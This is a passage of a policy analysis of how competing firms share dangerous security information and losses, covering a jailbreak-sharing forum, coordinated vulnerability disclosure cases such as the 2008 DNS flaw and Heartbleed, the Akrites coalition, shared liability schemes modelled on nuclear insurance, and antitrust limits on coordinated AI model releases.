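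IBBIS can tolerate free-riding because Microsoft and its partners had already produced the data and Microsoft paid for its upkeep. Scientists who use the data without contributing don't reduce what is available to others. The Forum, however, needs its members to keep finding new jailbreaks and sharing them. An endowment could pay for storing sensitive artifacts, or for independent researchers to search for jailbreaks, but it wouldn't give Google a reason to share the jailbreaks its own staff had found.

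The Forum could still borrow a good deal from IBBIS. If it wants to give outsiders artifacts that are too sensitive to publish, it will need someone to vet applicants, and an independent committee would raise less suspicion that members were excluding competitors. A rule for releasing old material would also be useful, but harder to set than in biology, because old jailbreaks can still work on open-weight models. Committee review is also too slow for some threat information, because an attacker can change a network address in minutes, whereas a toxin dataset may stay hazardous for years.

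The Forum could also exclude members that don't contribute, but that would leave their models easier to misuse. A company that uses shared information without contributing still makes its own model safer, which helps the public. The harm comes mainly from discouraging the companies that do contribute. A reasonable compromise would be for the Forum to warn any developer about a jailbreak known to work on its model, but share the full repositories and test sets only with companies that add to them.

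## Joint disclosure and repair of software flaws

Competing software companies have shared dangerous information with each other for decades, because their products often contain the same code. If a bank, a phone company and a hospital use the same encryption library, a flaw in it exposes all three, and one repair can protect them.

A list of unpatched flaws is dual-use because programmers repairing a flaw and attackers exploiting it both need to know where it is and what triggers it. In June 2026, a group of companies that had agreed to repair open-source software together wrote in Akrites' *Open Letter* that an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package is "in effect, a weapon".

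### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an encryption library. Under coordinated disclosure, she first reports it privately to the library's maintainers, with enough detail for them to reproduce it. They confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is. She and the maintainers then agree on an *embargo*, a period during which nobody may make the flaw public. The maintainers write and test a repair, and warn companies that ship the library in their products so that those companies can prepare updates. When the embargo ends, everyone publishes at the same time.

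In joint disclosure, companies affected by the same software flaw release their updates together because attackers can learn about the flaw from a patch. A company that released its update a week early would endanger the other companies' customers.

An embargo depends on trust. People label what they share by colour, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone), but the labels have no legal force, as the 30 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. Secrecy during an embargo is a weakest-link good, since one careless recipient can end it. If each organisation that knows about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200.

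A long embargo also gives attackers time to find the flaw themselves. If they have a 5% chance of doing so each week, the chance is 10% over two weeks and 49% over thirteen. But a short embargo may end before the repair is ready, and any company that isn't told about the flaw during the embargo will have no update to offer its customers when the flaw is made public.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. A DNS server looking up a bank's address sent a query with a random number between 0 and 65,535, and accepted the first reply with the same number. An attacker could try to guess the number and send forged replies. Experts had thought this attack was slow, because after a failed attempt the server stored the true answer,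 often for hours. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could ask the server about an endless series of made-up addresses within the bank's domain. Each gave a new chance to guess, and one success could redirect all the bank's traffic.

On 31 March, 16 experts met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair, as Joshua Davis recounted in *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (2008). Their fix made servers randomise a second number that a forged reply would also have to match, which raised the possible combinations to as many as 4 billion. Because the patch made forgery harder in general, it revealed little about Kaminsky's trick. On 8 July Microsoft, Cisco, the maintainers of the most widely used DNS software and many others released their updates together.

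Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk on 6 August, but the secret lasted only 13 more days. On 21 July a researcher outside the group guessed the trick on his blog, and a security firm that knew the details confirmed the guess by briefly posting them. Attack code was public within two days. At that point, about half of the servers that people tested on Kaminsky's website were still vulnerable.

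Even so, the case is a good argument for coordinated disclosure. Competitors kept the flaw secret for more than three months while they had no repair to offer, and it leaked only after careful operators had almost two weeks to install one.

### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18

On 1 June 2017, Google told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later known as Spectre and Meltdown. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces that a malicious program can use to work out passwords and other secrets. Many companies had to know about the flaws because repairing them required changes to chips' internal software, operating systems and web browsers.

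Google normally publishes after 90 days, but it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. Linux developers do most of their work in public, and outsiders noticed them hurrying through an unusually large change. In late December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips didn't need it, which strongly hinted at the cause. The Register, a technology news site, reported the problem on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

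Some projects weren't warned in time. The developers of the operating system FreeBSD heard in late December, while OpenBSD's developers and several smaller cloud companies learned about the flaws from the news. OpenBSD had no repair for Meltdown until late February. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't warned the government's cyber-response team before the news broke. The companies had kept the group small to prevent a leak, which gave large firms months to prepare that their smaller competitors didn't have.

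Two other research teams independently found Meltdown in 2017. They reported it responsibly, but their success suggests that an attacker could have found it too.

### Heartbleed and the cost of maintenance

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being available to write the repair. On 7 April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, announced a flaw known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim it was 64,000, and receive the contents of nearby server memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. According to the security firm TrustedSec, thieves used Heartbleed to take the records of 4.5 million patients from an American hospital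 chain.

OpenSSL's users included some of the richest companies in the world, but it had only one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL foundation, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, though it also earned money from contracts. Nearly all the companies that used OpenSSL left others to pay for it.

Later that month, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or at least $3.9 million in total. Some of this paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The companies could evidently have afforded this earlier, but they acted together only after a public disaster. More money might not have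 prevented Heartbleed, though, since a second programmer had reviewed the faulty code and missed the mistake.

### Early notice in return for work

The linux-distros mailing list has tried to reduce free-riding without charging anyone. Its 20 members, including Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu, make Linux distributions, which are versions of the operating system packaged for users. People who find flaws use the list to warn all the members at once. For example, according to records from Openwall (2026), the security project that runs the list, OpenSSL's maintainers warned members about a set of flaws on 13 January 2026 and published the details as planned on 27 January.

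Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits an embargo to 14 days and recommends less than seven. Members may use a warning only to prepare repairs for their own users, apart from rare emergency changes to their own systems. They can't tell their customers or the rest of their company, or release the repair before the embargo ends. An applicant needs users outside its own organisation, at least a year's record of releasing repairs within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, and a trusted person to vouch for it. It must also be willing to contribute work.

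A patch is a public good, but early notice of a flaw is a club good available only to the list's members, so its administrator can ask them for work in return. *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (Solar Designer, 2017), written by the administrator, lists 22 jobs for members to share, such as testing patches and watching for leaks. He soon asked, "No volunteers so far?" Hatle (2017), of the software company Wind River, offered to take a more active role in some administrative tasks but said the company didn't have time to do it alone. Solar Designer answered that all the administrative jobs together would take about an hour a day.

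Members have since taken on most of the jobs, and Wind River is now the backup for checking new reports. But Red Hat and Ubuntu lead all five of the claimed technical jobs, and six of the 20 members have no assigned job. Job assignments are only a rough measure of free-riding, because those six may help informally and a member with an assigned job may do very little. Still, asking members to sign up for particular jobs seems to have worked better than a general appeal.

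Most of the embargoes are short, and half of the 139 reports in the first ten months of 2026 became public in less than seven days. A few stayed private for more than a month despite the limit, and others became public almost at once. In May, members expected five days to prepare for a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag but got only four hours.

### Akrites

On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to repair flaws in critical open-source software. Counting GitHub separately from its owner Microsoft, it had 20 founders:

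- AI, cloud and technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Cisco, GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Red Hat
- security and software-supply companies: Chainguard, Endor Labs, RapidFort, Sonatype and Zscaler
- banks and telecoms companies: Citi, JPMorganChase, Ericsson and Vodafone
- a nonprofit: the Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language

Akrites is a pool, because several AI developers contribute to it and none of them controls it. Its members share labour, money and information about flaws, but not their models.

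Akrites members fund a shared response team and follow a single disclosure process. Every report is initially labelled red, so only the people assigned to the case can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. The team checks the report, removes duplicates and works with the project's maintainers on a repair. It also contacts affected organisations and prepares a public advisory, as Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026) describes. The repair goes into the original project on the maintainers' terms, so companies don't each end up with their own patched version. If an important package no longer has a maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and repair the latest version itself.

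Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on which of three tiers it chooses. The founders' letter is less strict and lets a participant contribute engineers, work on repairs or fund the people who do. Higher tiers bring more benefits. If these included earlier warning of flaws, companies would have a strong reason to pay, but Akrites would risk repeating the unfairness of the Spectre embargo.

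Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that Akrites had already received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. Its engineers were building a system that uses AI to spot duplicates and draft patches, and Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September. It is unclear whether it did, and there is little public evidence of how many flaws Akrites has repaired.

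Akrites also has rivals. By September, companies had announced five such efforts in about two months, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). One is Lightwell, a $5 billion project from IBM and Red Hat for Red Hat's business customers, although both companies also helped found Akrites. The US government started its own clearinghouse for flaws, Gold Eagle, in July. If each group runs its own disclosure process, maintainers will again get the same report from several places. Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*, the launch notice for another independent effort, by a group of financial companies, warned that such efforts could cause fragmentation and tie customers to particular suppliers.

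### Comparing the money with the flaws

In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Two Linux Foundation programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, and it also provided the first funding for Akrites. In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem that AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought maintainers needed help sorting through reports of flaws.

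| Date | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2014 | About $2,000 a year in donations | OpenSSL |
| April 2014 | $3.9 million over three years from 13 companies | OpenSSL and other widely used projects |
| March 2026 | $12.5 million from seven donors | Open-source security in general |
| June 2026 | One to ten engineers per member, plus fees | Repairs through Akrites |
| October 2026 | About $1.2 million of OpenAI's computing | One search of the Linux kernel |

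The grants are large by historical standards but small compared with the number of flaws. By November about 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unrepaired. Spending the whole $12.5 million on those would provide about $2,800 for each, or less than three days' work by an engineer who costs $1,000 a day, and would leave nothing for flaws that others had found. In the Linux kernel alone, OpenAI found 2,300 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them, according to the 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

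Engineers may matter more than grants. Anthropic reported about 30 new flaws per working day between late May and early November. If a repair takes one engineer two days, keeping up with these reports would take 60 engineers, or three from each of Akrites' 20 founders. The minimum of one engineer per founder would be enough to repair only ten flaws a day, so the backlog would grow, while ten per founder could repair 100 a day and clear it within a few months. Each company would prefer the others to send the extra engineers, so the minimum contribution is probably Akrites' most important rule.

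### What maintainers say

Maintainers used to complain mainly about bad reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because he was getting so many worthless AI-written reports. Robinson told Poireault that the reports had since become much better and that people like Stenberg had changed their minds about the tools. By then maintainers were struggling with the number of reports instead. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

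Some maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Coopersmith (2026), who quotes Stanley in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought that maintainers of Linux and several DNS servers seemed to agree. Duplicate reports support Stanley's argument, because if several honest researchers find the same flaw with the same tools, an attacker probably can too. But publishing a flaw before a repair exists saves every attacker the search, so the duplicates don't justify abandoning embargoes altogether. OpenStack was still sending embargoed warnings to the linux-distros mailing list in the summer.

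Shorter embargoes are a more moderate response. GNOME (2026), which makes a Linux desktop, shortened its disclosure deadline. The organiser of its security tracker thought this would probably have been an improvement even without AI. Most reports he receives now contain AI-written text, which some GNOME projects prohibit. He will no longer forward reports to those projects' own trackers, and will only tell their maintainers that a report exists.

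Some evidence suggests that the surge in flaw reports is less overwhelming in places. Wheeler (2026) quotes a June message in which Solar Designer wrote that traffic on the main public mailing list for open-source security was still below its pre-AI peak. But that list mostly carries flaws that are already public, so its traffic would not reflect much of the work piling up in private inboxes.

Maintainers have repaired only a small share of the confirmed flaws, though the share has grown. In June the head of Endor Labs said that they had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of flaws confirmed in recent months. His company sells security tools and benefits from alarm, but Anthropic's own figure was only slightly better at the time, and rose to 12% by November. During the ten days of OpenAI's search, other Linux contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind on their own,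 and people were publicly discussing about 300 more.

OpenAI promised to send patches with its reports, starting with the most serious. Hackaday's writer thought the patches seemed sound, partly because Torvalds hadn't publicly complained about them. This is weak evidence of their quality. Still, a tested patch leaves the maintainer less work than a description of the flaw alone.

### Who benefits without paying

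Almost everyone who uses a computer benefits from Akrites without paying for it. Some could easily afford to contribute. Apple and Meta both depend on open-source software, and Meta, then called Facebook, paid into the fund after Heartbleed, but neither company was a founder of Akrites. Both maintain their own large open-source projects, so they may be contributing in other ways.

Free-riding on the patches themselves does no harm. A clinic that installs a free update stops criminals from using its computers to attack others, so charging it for the update would be counterproductive. The harm comes when a company that could supply engineers leaves the repairs to others. Quincy Castro, security chief of Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had contacted his company after AI models found flaws that the banks weren't equipped to fix. Such a bank could pay for the repairs, and if it only reports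 the flaws, it leaves the work to a volunteer.

Akrites could reduce this by requiring members to supply a tested patch, or an engineer's time, with every flaw they report. The companies that find the most flaws would then do the most work, which seems fair because they also get the publicity. But the rule might encourage members to search less, or not to report what they find.

Paying for repairs also doesn't ensure that people install them. In mid-October the maintainers of Linux fixed a flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that could let an attacker control some servers without a password. At the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable, according to Hackaday, and a security researcher had counted about 2.1 million servers that attackers could reach through the affected feature. Akrites' founders say they will judge their success by how many systems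 install a patch, which is a sensible measure but hard to meet. They promise to repair only the latest version of an abandoned package, but a hospital may depend on equipment that runs a much older one. The financial companies' group plans to pay suppliers to repair older versions for 12 or 24 months, so a bank may get a repair that the hospital must buy or do without.

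## Sharing liability and losses

Suppose a developer would earn 8 by releasing a flaw-finding model but expects to lose 12 in blame and damages from its misuse. It therefore withholds the model. If a second developer has a similar model, the two can release together and split the loss. Each then earns 8 and expects to lose 6, so both release.

Splitting the loss does nothing for the people attackers harm. Suppose misuse costs outsiders 30 on average, whether one model is available or both, and the developers expect to lose only 12 because most victims never learn which model the attackers used. If hospitals and other defenders gain 40 from the release, it does more good than harm, and a developer acting alone would have been wrong to hold back. If defenders gain only 5, the release does more harm than good, even counting the 16 that the two developers earn. The developers release in both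 cases because their own earnings and losses don't change.

The example works only because the firms' earnings add up while their losses don't. If they compete for the same customers and earn 4 each, each expects a net loss of 2, so neither releases.

It also assumes that the firms split the blame. Each may instead suffer the full damage to its reputation, since newspapers can blame two companies as easily as one. If half of the 12 is reputational damage that each firm suffers in full, and they split the other half, each expects to lose 9 and withholds its model.

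Courts may not divide damages among the firms either. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to recover the others' shares. If one of two partners goes bankrupt, the other pays both shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, proposes this rule for negligent users of generative AI and the negligent companies that deploy it. Its reason is that jurors shift some of the blame from the AI system to its user, who may be unable to pay. It concludes that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company to get the victim paid. That should reassure a careful firm, but a firm that a jury finds slightly careless could still have to pay a reckless partner's share.

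### Making the rest of the industry pay

A firm can't lose more than it has. The expected loss of 12 might be a 1% chance of owing 1,200. A developer with assets of 500 then expects to lose only 5, so it releases the model alone, and if the disaster happens, its victims receive 700 less than they are owed. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. The unpaid 700 is the *residual liability*, the part of a damage award that the responsible firm can't pay.

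In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, published online in Lawfare, Friedman (2025) proposed that if a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should pay the rest. A formula would divide the amount among them in proportion to how risky each one was. The formula might use computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI. Friedman compares it to the way the agency that insures American bank deposits charges riskier banks more.

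Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion and the responsible firm can pay only $40 billion. Two other firms split the remaining $60 billion. If one is twice as risky as the other under the formula, it pays $40 billion and the other pays $20 billion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the riskier firm's expected cost from its competitor's mistakes is $400 million a year. It could save money by sending that competitor a jailbreak repository or paying for an audit of the competitor's models. Friedman expects firms to make agreements that include shared safety tools and outside audits, and to insure each other, as many large American law firms do.

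Auditing competitors also creates a free-rider problem. If ten firms share the risk equally, an audit that costs 10 and cuts their combined expected bill by 20 saves each firm only 2, so the firms would need rules on contributions, as a jailbreak pool does.

Friedman models his scheme on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer fails, the association in each state pays the insurer's customers, up to a limit, and charges the surviving insurers. If Friedman is right about incentives, insurers should have become more careful when states introduced these associations. *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) found that shareholder-owned insurers instead moved into riskier investments. This is the most direct evidence available on whether shared losses lead competitors to watch each other, and it is discouraging. But the guarantee also gave customers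 less reason to choose a safe insurer. Most victims of an AI disaster would never have chosen the developer, so they provide no such check for shared liability to weaken. Many states also let insurers recover the charges through lower taxes or higher premiums, which gave them less reason to monitor each other than Friedman's scheme would.

### Moral hazard, newcomers and foreign firms

*Moral hazard* is the temptation to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm pay everything it can before the others pay anything. The developer with 500 would still lose all 500, so it would have as much reason to be careful as it has now.

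Friedman worries, however, that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety research or put its staff and technology into worse hands. He therefore considers making the other firms pay sooner, either once losses reach a fixed sum or when a regulator decides they should. But if the others started paying once the developer had lost 300, its expected loss would fall from 5 to 3 and it would have less reason to be careful. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as a loan to the developer, or barring it from government grants. The loan is the better remedy, provided the developer survives long enough to repay it.

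The formula for dividing the excess is a bigger weakness. It relies on computing power, parameters and revenue, which mostly measure a firm's size. A developer that halved its model's danger by improving safeguards would owe as much as before, while one that recklessly trained a small model would owe little. Audit results would be a better basis, if auditors could agree on how to score them.

Friedman doesn't discuss new entrants. A startup with $1 billion could cause a $100 billion disaster and leave its competitors to pay the other $99 billion. Another firm's disaster could also bankrupt it, since even a 2% share of a $60 billion excess is $1.2 billion. Exempting startups would protect them from paying for other firms' disasters, but the other firms would still have to pay for disasters that startups cause. A law could require every newcomer to post a deposit or buy insurance before releasing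 a powerful model. Established developers would probably support that, partly because it would keep competitors out.

Foreign developers are harder to include. An American law could make joining the scheme a condition of selling to American customers, but it would have little power over a Chinese company whose published weights anyone can download. If American developers had to cover disasters caused by that company's models, they would be paying for a firm they couldn't inspect. If they didn't, the company's American victims would get nothing from the scheme, and the company could undercut competitors that were paying into it.

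Joint releases also fit the scheme badly. Friedman has in mind one responsible firm, with the rest of the industry covering the excess. If the five leading developers release their models together and a court holds all five responsible, few firms are left to do that. The sums may also be too large for any group of companies. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Ten developers that could each pay $100 billion would cover a sixteenth of that.

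Friedman acknowledges that none of this matters unless courts hold developers liable. Legislators have been reluctant to make that easier. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report their risks but doesn't focus on making them liable for harm, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The law also limits fines to $1 million per violation.

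### How nuclear operators share losses

American nuclear operators have shared the cost of accidents for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when investors were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability for an accident. The law now provides two layers of coverage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

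If an accident costs the public $10 billion, the insurance pays $500 million and the operators owe $100 million for each reactor. They owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they could take just over four years to pay. The two layers provide at most $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. If an accident costs $20 billion, Congress has to decide whether anyone pays the remaining $3.7 billion.

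In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Compensation can also be quick. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how willingly the operators of a hundred reactors would pay for an accident at another company's plant.

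Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service, the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion, whereas the American scheme would provide $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

The law is also much easier on small reactors, which shows how a shared scheme might treat newcomers. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, the plant's owner wouldn't have to contribute to the second layer. A single insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover the plant, and the federal government would pay any further damages up to a total of $560 million. This makes it cheaper to try a new design, but taxpayers carry risk that the older operators would otherwise share.

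The second layer probably gives operators little reason to watch each other. If the chance of an accident bad enough to trigger the full charge is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected cost is about $166,000 a year per reactor. By comparison, a site with one reactor pays an average of $1.1 million a year for its basic liability insurance. The charge is also the same for well-run and badly run reactors.

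A second kind of insurance puts stronger pressure on operators. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of cover at each site for cleaning up the plant itself, and only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), currently provides it. NEIL is a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, so each operator helps pay for the others' damage. It inspects members' plants against its own standards and also considers safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The industry founded the institute after Three Mile Island, and it sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. An operator that disliked the inspections could not switch to another insurer.

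Even so, these inspections needed the backing of a regulator. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) describes how the Institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's two top executives left.

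### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear operators had little to lose by helping each other. When they set up these arrangements, most were utilities with a local monopoly, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that could be used to take its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's unreleased models would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. An AI mutual could employ its own inspectors, but they would need the same access to secrets and might later work for a competitor.

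The NRC also knows where every reactor is and can refuse to license a new one, so no operator can leave the scheme and keep operating. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to train or release a model, and once a developer publishes a model, thousands of people may run copies of it.

It is usually obvious which plant an accident happened at, but an attacker might use one company's model to find a flaw, an open model to write the attack and a third model to choose victims. Each developer could argue that one of the others should pay first, and a scheme that begins with a single responsible firm would stall in court.

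A reactor's output is also a reasonable guide to how much radioactive material it contains, and therefore to the harm it could do. A model's size is a much poorer guide to its danger, which can change after release when somebody discovers a new jailbreak. The equal charge per reactor is already rather crude, and an equal charge per model would make even less sense.

### Liability during a defensive window

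Liability can also affect what defenders do with early access to a model. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A defensive window lets the bank search first, and the bank's liability determines how hard it searches during that time. Gans's policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small.

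Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm from a breach can be better for society than making it pay for all of it. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws hurries to find one first, which cancels some of the benefit of the repairs.

In an invented example, a breach would do 100 of harm and has a 50% chance of happening. The bank could spend 12 on repairs that would cut that chance by 20 percentage points if the attacker kept working at the same pace. A fully liable bank makes the repairs because it expects them to save it 20. But the attacker speeds up in response, so the chance of a breach falls only to 42%, and the bank has spent 12 to reduce expected harm by 8. A bank liable for half the harm would expect to save only 10, so it doesn't make the repairs, and society is 4 better off than under full liability.

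This result changes if the bank has a window to make its repairs before the attacker gets the model. The attacker can't undo the repairs by hurrying, so the chance of a breach falls to 30%. The repairs now cost 12 and reduce the expected loss by 20. Full liability becomes the better rule, because a bank liable for half the harm would save only 10 and still not make the repairs. Gans finds more generally that a longer window strengthens the case for high liability, and that full liability is best when the window is long enough.

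But a window also keeps the model from other potential users. Suppose this reduces the value of general release by a tenth. The table gives the net benefit to society, using full liability for staged access and half liability for immediate release. Withholding counts as zero because it brings neither benefit nor harm.

| Value of general release | Withhold | Staged access | Immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
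| 40 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 60 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 48 | 50 |

Withholding the AI model is best if it is worth less than about 47 to the public, and immediate release is best if it is worth more than 80. In Gans's model, too, a more valuable product can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. If AI makes searching faster for both sides, staged access becomes the best choice in more cases, but the window doesn't need to be longer.

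*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes a stronger case for staged access. It models a lab deciding when to give a defender and an attacker access. Equal improvements in AI help the attacker more, because a defender has to build and test a patch for a flaw, while an attacker only has to exploit it. Giving defenders early access was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases. The inputs came partly from language models questioned in the style of an expert survey, so the percentages are less reliable than the reasoning.

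Neither model includes several competing developers. In the table, withholding scores zero only because the attacker can't get a similar model elsewhere. If a competitor releases one, the harm occurs anyway and the window closes early. Developers could agree on a common window and make any member that released early pay for breaches that occurred before the agreed date. In the earlier example of joint restraint, a firm gained 5 by abandoning the restraint, so an expected bill of more than 5 would deter it.

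High liability is also hard to justify for a bank that doesn't get early access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that firms outside Project Glasswing had only considerably weaker tools during the programme's window. Making them pay in full for breaches would penalise them partly for a choice Anthropic made.

### What insurers will cover

Commercial insurance could make some of these arrangements unnecessary, but insurers have mostly been retreating from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* criticizes insurers for excluding AI risks when they could be setting the standards a business must meet to get cover. It cites a 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance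 research group, in which generative AI failed three of nine usual tests of insurability and had difficulty with five more.

In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when a business's AI tools perform badly. A policy like this may help a shop whose chatbot promises the wrong refund, but it is far too small for a developer worried about a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the insurance each nuclear site must carry.

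Insurers may become more willing to cover AI risks as they gain experience. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) points to cyber insurance, which was hard to get when insurers had little data on past losses and became easier to buy as incidents accumulated. This path is plausible for common accidents but less helpful for catastrophes, because insurers would have enough data to calculate a premium only after an unacceptable number had occurred.

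Researchers also disagree about whether insurance would make developers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will set prices that reward safety. A reply from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers could find out which practices reduce harm and spread them. NEIL's example supports the reply, but NEIL is a mutual with a captive market. An ordinary insurer that demanded intrusive inspections could lose customers to one that didn't.

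AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is set aside beforehand, compensation for victims doesn't depend on the developer or its competitors staying solvent. If each developer issued its own bond, a reckless one would have to offer investors more interest. A joint bond for five developers would spread that extra cost among all of them, so the reckless firm would free-ride on the reputation of the other four.

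Joint releases are especially unattractive to insurers. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for one customer's accident. If five developers publish similar models on the same day, a single attack could produce claims against all five. A mutual insurer owned by the developers would have the same problem. If each of the five paid 20 into a fund, the fund could cover a claim of 100 against any one of them, but only a fifth of the total if all five faced such a claim at once.

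## Antitrust law and coordinated release

A developer that agrees with its rivals to hold back a model may be breaking the law, even if everyone wants to prevent a disaster. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the statute as banning only unreasonable restraints.

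Courts use two tests. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their effects. For other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of proposals to slow AI development, the choice of test would decide the case. If a court thought an agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, a safety justification would probably fail.

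A joint delay can look like a restriction of output because it has the same immediate effect. If five developers hold back their flaw-finding models for six months, hospitals and banks have fewer models to choose from, and the developers can keep charging for the old ones.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence of an agreement not to compete on price. An American engineers' society had forbidden its members to do so, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether an agreement helps or harms competition. They don't consider whether competition is good for the public, and any exception should come from Congress. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees,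 and who argued that better pay would give defendants a better defence.

A case about car exhaust is a closer parallel to AI. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to pool their research on pollution controls and share the patents for free. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had also agreed to hold back the equipment until dates that suited them all. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. But the case shows why antitrust officials don't simply accept competitors' word that they are cooperating for the public's benefit.

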